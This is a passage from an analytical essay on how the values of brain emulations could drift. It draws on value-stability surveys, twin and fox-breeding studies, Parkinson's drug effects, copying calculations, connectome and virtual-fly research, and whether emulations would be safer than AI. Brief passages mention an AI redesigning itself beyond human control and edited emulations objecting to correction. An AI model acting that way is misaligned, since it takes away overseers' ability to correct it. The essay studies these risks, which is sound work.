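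The obvious justification is that the alternative would be worse. OpenMind might say that if it treated Emma well, less scrupulous companies would overtake it. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning helps to create the race it describes, since every company can use it. The defence is stronger for Shulman's treaty monitors, who would exist to end the race, than for a company trying to win it. It would still need evidence that gentler methods, such as letting the monitors live longer or retiring them at a slow speed instead of deleting them, couldn't work.

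Bradley and Saad also think Emma should have the opportunity to reflect on her values and perhaps change them. Daily resets would deny the judge that opportunity, because they are meant to prevent such changes. The court could let one copy run without resets and ask her every year whether to replace the saved state, and the original judge could question her. This would let the lineage revise its values, but someone would still have to decide which of the two judges to believe.

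## Evidence from people, animals and altered brains

Psychologists have surveyed living people for twelve years, breeders have recorded how strong selection changes behaviour, and doctors have seen drugs change what their patients want. Nobody can run an emulated judge for twelve years to see how far her opinions move, so all this evidence comes from biological brains. It can therefore test the premises of the arguments about drift but not their conclusions.

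The results are easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ from one another. If people's scores on a value follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average cares about it more than 84 per cent of people do.

### Twelve years of the same people

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. In seven rounds, the participants answered questions about nine broad values, such as benevolence, security, power and hedonism. For each value, the researchers checked whether the people who cared most about it in 2008 still did in 2020. The correlation between the first and last answers averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean everyone had kept their place in the ranking and 0 would mean the first answers did not predict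 the last.

That suggests a lot of change, but much of it is probably noise in the questionnaire. Answers from 2008 and 2009 correlated at only 0.53, and answers three years apart correlated almost exactly as strongly. If real change had caused the low one-year figure, the three-year figure should have been much lower. If we assume that nobody's values truly changed in a single year, we can correct for the noise by dividing the twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53, which gives about 0.83.

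As a rough estimate, if two copies of one person each changed as much as these Dutch adults did, independently of each other, then after twelve years they would differ a little over half as much as two strangers do. Copies doing the same job would probably change in similar ways and so diverge less.

Some people changed far more than others. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values at the start and at the end. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and at least one person had almost reversed the order. Careless answers may explain the most extreme cases. If even a few of these changes were real, they matter more for emulations than for humans, because an employer could copy the one worker in a thousand whose values had changed in a profitable direction.

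Values are also less stable in younger people. The twelve-year correlation was 0.34 among the youngest group, who were in their teens and twenties at the start, and 0.47 among baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found a similar pattern in two German panels. One followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and the other drew on 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Values kept changing until about age 40, with people coming to care more about others, order and tradition, and less about success and power. An employer who saved a copy of a worker at 25 should therefore expect more drift than one who saved her at 50, which is roughly the age Hanson expects most emulations to have reached.

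In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. They found that the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. Personality traits showed no such pattern. This is mildly reassuring about divergence, since a devout emulation's faith should be among the last of its values to change. It isn't reassuring about founder selection, which can make devout people rare without weakening anyone's faith.

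These results may not apply to emulations, for two reasons. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most studies that follow the same adults are short, with gaps of three months to three years between surveys. Even 26 years is very short compared with the 1,000 years that an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through in one calendar year.

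People also choose much of their own surroundings. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that surveyed English police trainees before training and again nine months later. The results fitted the idea that people select settings that suit the values they already hold. If our values stay stable partly because we choose jobs and friends that suit them, an emulation whose owner makes those choices for her might change faster than the Dutch did.

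### Do twins who live together grow apart?

Hanson expected copies to try to differ, based on a claim that identical twins who live together are "much more different from each other" than twins reared apart. The published data don't support a large difference, and they may not support the claim at all.

*Resemblance in Appearance and the Equal Environments Assumption in Twin Studies* (Plomin, Willerman and Loehlin, 1976) cites two studies, from 1937 and 1962, in which identical twins reared together gave less similar answers to personality questionnaires than those reared apart. This could mean that twins who grow up together try to be different, but the samples were small and many of the differences could have been chance. Plomin and his colleagues also had mothers rate 120 pairs of identical twins, aged about three and a half on average. If twins try to be different, the pairs that people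 most often mixed up should have had the least similar personalities. There were hints of this, but they involved different traits in each of the study's two samples, and none was statistically significant.

The Finnish evidence is mixed. In *Finnish twins reared apart III personality factors*, identical twins reared apart differed by 1.8 points on a scale of extraversion, compared with 2.4 points for those reared together, as Hanson would expect. But *Change in Cohabitation and Intrapair Similarity of Monozygotic (MZ) Cotwins* (Kaprio, Koskenvuo and Rose, 1990) reports that adult identical twins who had separated early, or who seldom met, were less alike. Contact may have kept the others similar, or twins with little in common may have stopped visiting each other.

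The best-known comparison of twins reared apart and together is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which gave more than 100 sets of separated twins or triplets a week of tests each. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reports that identical twins reared apart were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as those reared together. Social attitudes are the closest of these to values.

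*Personality similarity in twins reared apart and together* (1988) could have missed a modest effect because it compared 217 identical pairs reared together with only 44 reared apart. A correlation of 0.5 based on 44 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. Many supposedly separated twins in such studies had also been in contact while growing up, and some had lived together for a time, which would make any difference harder to detect.

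Twins give little reason to think that copies would make each other more different. The comparison is imperfect, because twins compete for their parents' attention as children, while copies would meet as adults who remember the same childhood. A family of a million copies might still produce rebels, but Hanson would need other evidence for that.

### What passes to biological descendants

How fast values would change if nobody built emulations depends partly on genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes, so a heritability of 0.4 for a value doesn't mean that genes supply 40 per cent of any one person's attachment to it.

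*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Growing up in the same family generally had a weaker effect, while experiences that twins didn't share mattered for every value.

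These figures may be too high. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a critique of the method, reports that twin studies put the heritability of behavioural problems at 58 per cent, while studies that measure DNA directly find 6 per cent. DNA studies miss some genetic effects, so the true figure could be anywhere in between. Either way, children inherit their parents' values much less exactly than a copy inherits an original's.

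Natural selection on behaviour is also slow. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) measured it in Iceland, using a genetic score that partly predicts how long people stay in education. Icelanders with high scores had fewer children and had them later. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only some of the relevant genes, and the researchers thought the full genetic component might be falling two or three times as fast. These rates amount to between 0.025 and 0.075 standard deviations per 25-year generation. Staying in education isn't a value, but few other behaviours have such good data. Icelanders also spent far longer in education by the end of this period, so social change easily outweighed the genetic trend.

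Culture changes values much faster than genes do. In the Dutch survey, the pre-war generation and the Millennials, born very roughly fifty years apart, differed in 2008 by an average of 0.8 standard deviations per value. This figure is calculated from Leijen and colleagues' estimates, using the standard deviation among people of the same generation, sex and education.

Part of that gap was due to age, and by 2020 it had shrunk to about 0.5 standard deviations. Millennials had lost much of their extra taste for excitement and cared more about security than before. They still valued pleasure far more than the oldest group did, which looks like a lasting difference between generations. Dividing these gaps over two generations gives a cultural baseline of about 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations per generation. This crude estimate comes from one rich country and may still include some effects of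 age.

Opinions on particular moral questions can move faster still. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023. If sympathy for it follows a bell curve, and people say yes above a fixed level of sympathy, then average sympathy rose by about 1.2 standard deviations in those 27 years. This change, which involved no copying or editing of brains, is a difficulty for the view that our biological descendants would keep roughly the same values as ours, although many Americans who changed their minds would say that they had corrected a mistake.

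### Breeding tame foxes

Foxes, unlike humans, reproduce quickly enough for an experiment in strong selection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999) described the results in *Early Canid Domestication*. The team began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation they tested how the young foxes reacted to people, then typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed.

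By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These "elite" foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. So selection alone can make a rare disposition normal within a human lifetime.

Animal breeders predict such changes with the breeder's equation:

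response = heritability × selection difference

The selection difference is how far the chosen parents stand above their generation's average, and the response is how far their offspring stand above that same average. Trut put the heritability of the foxes' reaction to people at about 0.35. If the researchers had been able to pick exactly the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females, the parents would have been about 1.7 standard deviations above average. The equation multiplies this by the heritability, which gives a predicted gain of 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

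The real gain was far smaller. The share of elite pups rose from 18 to 35 per cent over ten generations, which needs a rise in average tameness of only about half a standard deviation. One likely reason is that the researchers sorted foxes into a few broad classes, so they couldn't tell which of the top-scoring animals was tamest. They also had to avoid inbreeding. An employer choosing whom to copy would also have to rely on imprecise tests, but wouldn't have to avoid inbreeding.

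Belyaev and Trut started with farmed foxes rather than wild ones. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2020) traced the founding population to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and sometimes chose the tamer ones. Trut herself had written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. The experiment therefore shows how fast selection can spread a disposition that some animals already have, but it is weaker evidence about how selection could create a new one.

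This criticism matters less for emulations than for the history of dogs, because founder selection also works only on dispositions that some scanned person already has. It matters more for the idea that selecting docile emulations would change much else about them, for which the foxes are weak evidence. Trut reported that tameness brought floppy ears, white patches and other changes, but Lord and her colleagues found that some of these features, including the white patches, were present in farmed foxes before Belyaev began.

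### Treatments that change what people want

Doctors treating Parkinson's disease have accidentally tested a form of brain editing. The disease kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine and ease stiffness and slowness. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, binge-eat or pursue sex compulsively.

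Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found at least one of these four problems in 17.1 per cent of those taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others. By the same bell-curve reasoning as before, that difference amounts to a shift of about half a standard deviation in the tendency towards compulsive behaviour. The patients weren't randomly assigned to drugs, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the shift.

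The risk looks larger when doctors follow patients over time. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) tracked 411 people and estimated that about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop an impulse control disorder within five years, against 12 per cent of those who never had, a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. The disorders gradually faded in patients who stopped taking the drug, which is good evidence that the drug was causing them.

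These patients' values have changed in Hanson's broad sense, which includes desires. But many are ashamed of their gambling and hide it, so their convictions seem to have survived. The new desires might wear down those convictions over time, or a second alteration might remove the shame.

The drug's makers wanted to help people move, but its crude change to one chemical system also altered what some patients wanted. Testing how well they walked would not have revealed this. An engineer adjusting an emulation's alertness could likewise miss a change in what the copy wants if she tested only its work.

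Electrical stimulation can also alter decisions. Surgeons treat some Parkinson's patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps to hold back actions. People normally slow down when two options look almost equally good, but *Hold Your Horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) found that patients sped up when the stimulation was on. Later experiments have found similar effects. The stimulation changed patients' caution more than their desires, but a judge who became hastier might pass different sentences even if her views about justice stayed the same.

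The evidence on psychedelics is less settled. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical Experiences Occasioned by the Hallucinogen Psilocybin Lead to Increases in the Personality Domain of Openness*, gave psilocybin to 52 volunteers. Those who had a full mystical experience scored higher on openness, which includes curiosity and love of art, and their scores were still above their original level more than a year later. But Schmid and Liechti (2018), in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, found no change in personality a year after a small group of healthy volunteers took LSD. Most volunteers for such trials also hope the experience will change them, which makes the positive results harder to trust.

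### A calculation for one round of copying

The breeder's equation also gives a rough estimate of the effect of founder selection. A copy inherits everything its original has, including the effects of upbringing and luck, so the heritability term is about 1 instead of 0.35. If a company tests a million people whose productivity follows a bell curve and copies only the most productive one, that person will on average be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

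response in productivity = 1 × 4.9 = 4.9 standard deviations

Now take a value that the company doesn't test for, and suppose that it has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity. Its average should move by the correlation times the change in productivity:

response in the value = 0.2 × 4.9 ≈ 1 standard deviation

Nobody has measured the right correlation for most values. Barrick and Mount (1991), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, combined 117 studies and found that conscientiousness correlated at about 0.2 with performance at work. Conscientiousness is a personality trait with an obvious connection to doing a job well, so many values probably have weaker correlations. The table therefore includes a lower figure. It also includes a value that the company selects on directly, such as willingness to work for very little pay.

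| Source of change | Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on the Icelandic education score | 0.025 to 0.075 | 25 years |
| Broad values between Dutch generations | 0.25 to 0.4 | 25 years |
| American opinion on same-sex marriage | 1.2 | 27 years |
| Copying, with a correlation of 0.05 | 0.25 | One round |
| Copying, with a correlation of 0.2 | 1 | One round |
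| Copying that selects on the value itself | 4.9 | One round |

With a correlation of 0.2, one round of copying moves a value at least 13 times as far as a generation of natural selection moved the Icelandic score, but only about 2.5 to 4 times as far as a generation of cultural change moves broad values. This shift is slightly smaller than the change in American opinion on same-sex marriage. With a correlation of 0.05, copying moves a value no further than cultural change does. The calculation therefore supports Hanson's contrast with biological evolution much better than it supports a contrast with human history. However, if employers select directly for a value, a single round could move the average far beyond anything in the survey data.

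These figures may be too high. A correlation that holds among ordinary workers may not hold for the best one in a million. Employers' tests would also be imperfect, and if their scores correlated at 0.7 with real productivity, the shift of about 1 standard deviation would fall to about 0.7. The size of the pool matters much less. Choosing one person in seven million, as in *The Age of Em*, rather than one in a million raises the shift only from 0.97 to 1.06.

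If the most productive person had children instead of copies, the effect would be much smaller. With an average partner and a heritability of 0.4 for the value, the children would average about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on it, assuming the value's link to productivity is as genetic as the value itself. They would also make up a tiny share of the next generation, while copies of one worker could fill a whole profession.

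Chance can also shift a profession's values. If everyone in the profession is a copy of one woman, the profession's average on every value is the same as hers. On a value unrelated to productivity, a person picked at random is typically about 0.8 standard deviations above or below the mean, which is as large as the gap between the oldest and youngest Dutch generations in 2008. The typical accidental shift falls to 0.08 with 100 equally copied founders and to about 0.025 with 1,000. A rule requiring many founders would therefore greatly reduce accidental changes in values, but it would do very little to prevent changes that employers were selecting for.

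### Why the jump happens once

The equation also shows why, as Hanson argued, selection stalls after the first sorting. If the company tests its million copies again the next morning and picks the most productive, it gets the same woman back:

response = 1 × 0 = 0

Differences come back as the copies live. If they changed as much as the Dutch adults did, and independently of one another, after twelve years their values would have a bit over half the spread of the original population. If changes in their values and productivity had the same correlation of 0.2, picking the most productive of a million copies would move the value by about another 0.5 standard deviations. At 1,000 times human speed, the twelve years would take a little over four days.

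Repeating this every twelve lived years wouldn't necessarily add 0.5 each time, because the copies would be older and the surveys suggest that people change less after 40. An owner who returned to a younger saved state to avoid this would lose the changes built up since then, and one who reset the copies every day would never reach a second round. The figure also applies only if the copies have varied lives.

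Editing could create new differences without the wait. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 edited versions of the worker, and the edits have side effects on some value with a typical size of half a standard deviation, about the lower estimate for dopamine agonists. The best of the 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in output. If the side effects have a correlation of 0.2 with output, each round moves the value by about 0.3 standard deviations in a profitable direction, plus an accidental shift of about 0.5 in either direction. After ten rounds, the profitable shifts add up to about 3 standard deviations and the accidental ones to about 1.5, because accidental shifts partly cancel out.

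Those numbers depend heavily on the size of the side effects, and a drug that affects a whole chemical system may be a poor guide to the effects of careful software edits. If the typical side effect were a tenth as large, ten rounds of edits would move the value by about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly as much as a generation of ordinary cultural change does. But those ten rounds would take only as long as the engineers needed to design and test the edits.

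## What brain emulation research shows so far

All calculations about copying and editing assume an accurate emulation, but nobody has yet made one of any animal. Research on flies, worms and mice shows what a scan is likely to miss and how much people may need to understand about the brain before an emulation works. Both affect how fast values would drift, but we can't use this research to predict how an emulated person's values would change.

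### Maps of brains

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain. The diagram contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) have since mapped a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) puts the fly's nervous system at around 160,000 neurons.

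Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Software detected these, and people have only begun to check them. In a sample of human brain of similar size, people had fully checked 104 neurons out of about 16,000.

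An emulation also needs data on how neurons behave, which are even scarcer. No one has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a worm that has only about 300. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions. No model did well on all ten, and some of the features the researchers looked for were missing from every model.

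Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons. Schons explains that they guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

### The fly in the video

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

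Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described how the virtual fly worked. When the fly's leg touches sugar, the software activates the matching taste neurons in a model of the brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires if they reach a threshold. After 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few of the 1,000 or more neurons that carry commands from brain to body. It turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left". Separate programs then move the legs, the fly senses something new, and the cycle repeats.

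| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | A map of a real fly's brain |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Inferred from the likely chemical messenger |
| How each neuron responds | A simplified formula |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Links between brain and body | Partly chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Programs trained to imitate real flies |
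| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

The brain model dates from 2024, and its makers had checked it against real flies. Schons reports that its activity during feeding matched recordings reasonably well, although the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering. The checks on the combined brain and body are much less clear, and Eon does not explain in either of its posts what the 91 per cent measures.

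The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that most of the behavior came from the body model. The model could already walk and groom, so even random signals from the brain could have produced fly-like movement. The foundation argues that the proper test of an emulation is whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing anything in particular.

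The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two. The fly walked, which shows that a convincing walk is weak evidence of an accurate brain. The comparison with Eon's fly isn't exact, because Eon says it chose its links between brain and body by hand. Philip Shiu, who helped create the 2024 model and now works at Eon, conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

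In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a virtual fly. The network with a real fly's connections did better than those with shuffled or random connections, which suggests that real wiring makes the task easier to learn. But the training still supplied part of the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much of a fly one could recover from its wiring alone.

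An emulated lawyer could mislead her owners in the same way as the walking fly. If her software filled gaps in the scan with typical human responses, she might draft good contracts and converse pleasantly but care about different things than the woman who was scanned.

### What a scan could miss

A real fly doesn't always respond to sugar in the same way. Eon acknowledges that hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience all change a fly's behaviour, and that its model largely omits such internal states. The model can therefore reproduce feeding but not most of what motivates it, which is a serious omission for the study of values.

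Human motives depend on many processes that a wiring diagram doesn't show. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes several of them. In one, neurons release oxytocin in bursts when a baby suckles, which makes the mother's milk flow. These neurons coordinate their firing by releasing chemicals from the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread to neighbouring neurons. Researchers took decades to work this out because the neurons don't coordinate through ordinary connections.

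Another example is learning which foods to avoid. People who feel sick a few hours after eating something new often come to dislike it. In one part of the brain, a new taste starts chemical changes that last three to eight hours, presumably so that later nausea can be linked to the meal. An experimenter who studied those neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss these changes. An emulation built on her data might start with all of the original's food preferences but fail to acquire new ones normally.

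Byrnes also points to a large class of receptors that can change how a cell learns, which genes it uses or how much of a hormone it makes, over almost any length of time. If an emulation left these processes out, its values might be right at first but drift abnormally afterwards.

Hanson is more optimistic, arguing in a passage Byrnes quotes from *The Age of Em* that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell. Artificial ears already work without copying all the biology of an ear. This is reasonable evidence about the senses but weaker evidence about motivation, because hormones reach many cells at once and can change how they all respond.

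In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum questions whether copying a person's connectome would be enough to copy her psychology, and suspects that brain chemistry may matter too. Many philosophers think anything that plays the role of a belief is a belief, so software could have beliefs. Mandelbaum finds this view plausible for beliefs but much less so for motives and conscious experiences. If he is right, an emulation might know everything the original person knew without wanting what she wanted. But his argument is partly about what it means to want something. Software that behaved exactly like her would affect the world in the same way she would, whatever we called its inner states.

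The effect of a faulty scan could be large. Parkinson's drugs that imitate dopamine shifted patients' compulsive tendencies by about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, and an emulation with the wrong dopamine settings might change by a similar amount. This is only an analogy, since nobody knows what kind of error an emulation would contain. If all emulations used the same software, its errors could push their values in the same direction, so the whole population could drift before an employer chose anyone to copy.

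Engineers could correct such errors by improving the software and running the same person again, if the scan recorded the missing details. Otherwise they would have to scan someone else, since the original brain would no longer exist. The faulty emulations, like edited minds, might object to the correction.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic models rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. Such a model would fall short of emulation as Hanson imagines it, and it would have no original whose values it could preserve. Its makers would in effect choose its values when they chose the data, perhaps without noticing.

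### How to test whether someone's values survived

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a large set of tests to compare an emulation with its original. Some measure the network itself, such as how often neurons fire and which ones fire together. Others measure the person, for example by asking her to solve mazes, remember sequences of letters, name the ink colour of the printed word "red", or recall events that only she would know about. The emulation should match the original's performance rather than score well, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too.

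There is no agreed set of tests for whether an emulation is faithful, and Linssen and Koene don't think that passing one would prove it. They also recognise that accuracy costs money, because more detailed neurons and shorter time steps need more computing. Companies might therefore sell emulations of different quality at different prices, and the cheap ones could have mental disorders that don't occur in nature. A buyer who only wanted contracts drafted might reasonably choose the cheapest version that drafted them well, without paying to find out what else it had lost.

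A test of values would need to start before the scan, because scanning destroys the brain. It would also need to be far more accurate than ordinary questionnaires. In the Dutch survey, answers given a year apart correlated at 0.53. If measurement noise alone kept that correlation below 1, a person whose values hadn't changed would still differ from her earlier score by more than one standard deviation about three times in ten. A real shift of half a standard deviation would be impossible to distinguish from that noise.

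Testing many people would help detect a software fault that affected everyone similarly. If a company emulated 100 people in the same way and gave each of them the questionnaire before and after, the typical error in their average shift would be about 0.1 standard deviations, so an average shift of 0.5 would be obvious. The average would not reveal a fault that made half the people kinder and the other half crueller by the same amount. Detecting a shift of 0.5 in one person might take about forty sittings before the scan and forty after it, assuming that the errors in each sitting were independent. Unlike the original person, the emulation could take the questionnaire forty times from the same saved state, without getting bored or remembering earlier answers.

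The testers would also have to distinguish faults in the emulation from a person's normal reaction to becoming an emulation. Linssen and Koene expect people's personalities, needs, desires and goals to shift when they leave their bodies behind. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before experience has changed the person much. That makes sense for faults that show up at once, but it would miss problems with slow processes like the one that links food to sickness. Those would require further tests after weeks or months.

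A useful check would be to run the same scan with two versions of the software, one of which models a particular hormone in more detail. Both copies would know they were emulations and would live in identical surroundings. If they began to want different things, the added hormone detail would be the likely cause, though the test would have to run several times to rule out chance. Linssen and Koene recommend such comparisons for choosing technical settings. The method can't detect the effects of anything both versions leave out.

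Testers would need to observe what the emulation did with money, free time and other people, preferably over a long period and in different moods, because asking about its beliefs wouldn't be enough. Many of the Parkinson's patients who gambled were ashamed of it, so a survey of their convictions might have found nothing wrong. Testers would also have to decide how much change was acceptable. One fair standard would be how much the original's own behaviour varied from month to month.

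### Copying without understanding

Byrnes compares two kinds of emulation. The first is a "binary blob", a file that runs one smart, kind adult perfectly but that nobody can read. Random changes usually break it. The second comes from reverse engineering, or working out what the brain's parts do and why. Its software would have sensibly named components, perhaps including a "value function", and huge tables of numbers that held one person's memories and desires.

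The blob would suit anyone who wanted values to stay the same, because its owner couldn't do much to redesign it. The owner could still copy it, speed it up and restart it, which is enough for founder selection and divergence. Byrnes imagines that someone with a reverse-engineered emulation could train a new version with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace all its inborn drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price.

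Understanding the brain could make useful edits much cheaper to find. Suppose that one random change in a million makes an emulated lawyer better at her job, while an engineer who understands the brain gets one change in ten right. If running the emulation costs $500 a year, testing a change for a week costs a little under $10. Finding one useful change would then cost about $10 million by random trials and about $100 with the engineer. These success rates are invented, but any large gap between them would mean that useful edits accumulate much faster once people understand what they are editing.

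Byrnes would like it to be possible to emulate a brain without understanding how it works, but he doubts that it is. If researchers don't know what a group of neurons is for, they can't easily tell whether their model of it is wrong, or which missing detail would fix it. He mentions a circuit of about thirty neurons in the lobster's digestive system that scientists have studied for decades and still can't fully explain, even though they knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce.

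If he is right, the method that preserves a person's values most reliably also makes them easiest to change. To confirm that an emulation still had the original person's drives, engineers would need to know how the brain produces them, and that knowledge is most of what they would need to alter them. Modelling hormones properly has the same effect on a smaller scale. A model that leaves out dopamine may get someone's motives wrong, but including it gives the operator a way to adjust those motives.

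Operators might be able to adjust an emulation in some ways even if nobody understood it well. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could replace every neuron of one type with a different version, in one region or throughout the brain, while the emulation was running. This would be more like giving someone a drug than redesigning her, but drugs can change what people want.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests avoiding the neuroscience by recording an animal's surroundings and behaviour in great detail and training an artificial network to respond as the animal does. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the network would be closer to a simulation, since it needn't work as the brain does. It would also be opaque without being a blob in Byrnes's sense. Its makers could change its behaviour by training it further, but might have little idea what else they had changed.

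Andregg promises human uploads that would be "editable" and aligned with their owners' values. An upload could be both if she alone controlled the edits and made them cautiously. Understanding how the emulation works would help her check whether an edit had changed anything she cared about, but it would be just as useful to an employer who didn't care whether her values changed.

Byrnes thinks a well-run secret project could choose to do only safe things with reverse-engineered emulations, but he doubts it could keep its methods secret for long. Once the methods were public, somebody would try the dangerous experiments.

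Overall, this research makes Hanson's long period of cheap but barely editable emulations look less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The fly models reproduce some behaviour from wiring and very simple neurons, and emulating a human brain may require less precision than Byrnes expects. But they have reproduced only a few simple behaviours, such as feeding and grooming, and they largely leave out hunger and other internal states that change how a real fly behaves.

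### When it might arrive

Schons thinks someone could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. The essay on FlyWire reports that many fly neuroscientists had expected a real upload of a fly to take decades. Schons guesses that human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Mandelbaum is sceptical of an older estimate by Sandberg, which gave even odds of human emulation by 2064, because a scan that had to capture chemistry as well as wiring would be a much bigger task.

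Brain mapping costs have sometimes fallen faster than experts expected. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking a map of the whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks a complete map would take about five years and cost $100 million. But a map is only one part of an emulation, and nobody has a method for recording all the neurons in a mammal's brain.

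AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Language models already write software and hold long conversations, while Eon's emulated fly can't form a long-term memory. Schons estimates that the leading AI models of late 2025 had about a trillion adjustable numbers, roughly as many as a mouse emulation would need and about a thousandth of what a human one would. Emulation research now depends on AI. Google Research's PATHFINDER program has cut the human labour needed to check traced neurons by a factor of about 80. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulations would make AI safer, but he has become less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly.

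He doubts that AI will speed up every stage of emulation research, since people still have to prepare, slice and photograph real tissue. But much of the work of finding out what the brain's parts do is analysing data and testing models on a computer, so AI may speed up our understanding of brains more than the scanning of them (and that understanding could in turn speed up AI). Engineers might then know how to edit a human emulation by the time they had one to run.

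## Whether descent from emulations would be safer than AI

AI safety researchers have mostly been interested in emulations because they fear that someone might build a very powerful AI before anyone knows how to align it, which means making it want what its designers intend. Value drift would defeat this reason for preferring emulations only if their values ended up at least as far from ours as the AI's.

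### What a human starting point offers

An accurate emulation of a nurse would care about her patients from the start, and about many other things that nobody would think to list. Salamon and Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* calls emulations a relatively known quantity for this reason. Employers, courts and psychologists have long experience of people, so they would have some idea what to look for if the nurse began to lie. Lawmakers could also write rules for emulated workers before any existed, because they know roughly what people want and fear. An AI's motives might depend on a design that nobody has chosen yet.

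Companies might also have less room to trade safety for speed. A firm in a race could release an AI that did its job well even if the firm knew little about the AI's motives. But an emulation of a nurse that was accurate enough to do her job would presumably have most of her motives too. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, questions this because copying someone's values may take more accuracy than copying enough of her to be useful. The doubt seems reasonable, given that the virtual fly feeds with almost no model of hunger.

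Brains are also hard to improve. Salamon and Shulman compare them to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part breaks others. An AI with a tidier design might redesign itself, use its new abilities to do so again, and soon be far beyond human control. An emulation probably couldn't do that at first.

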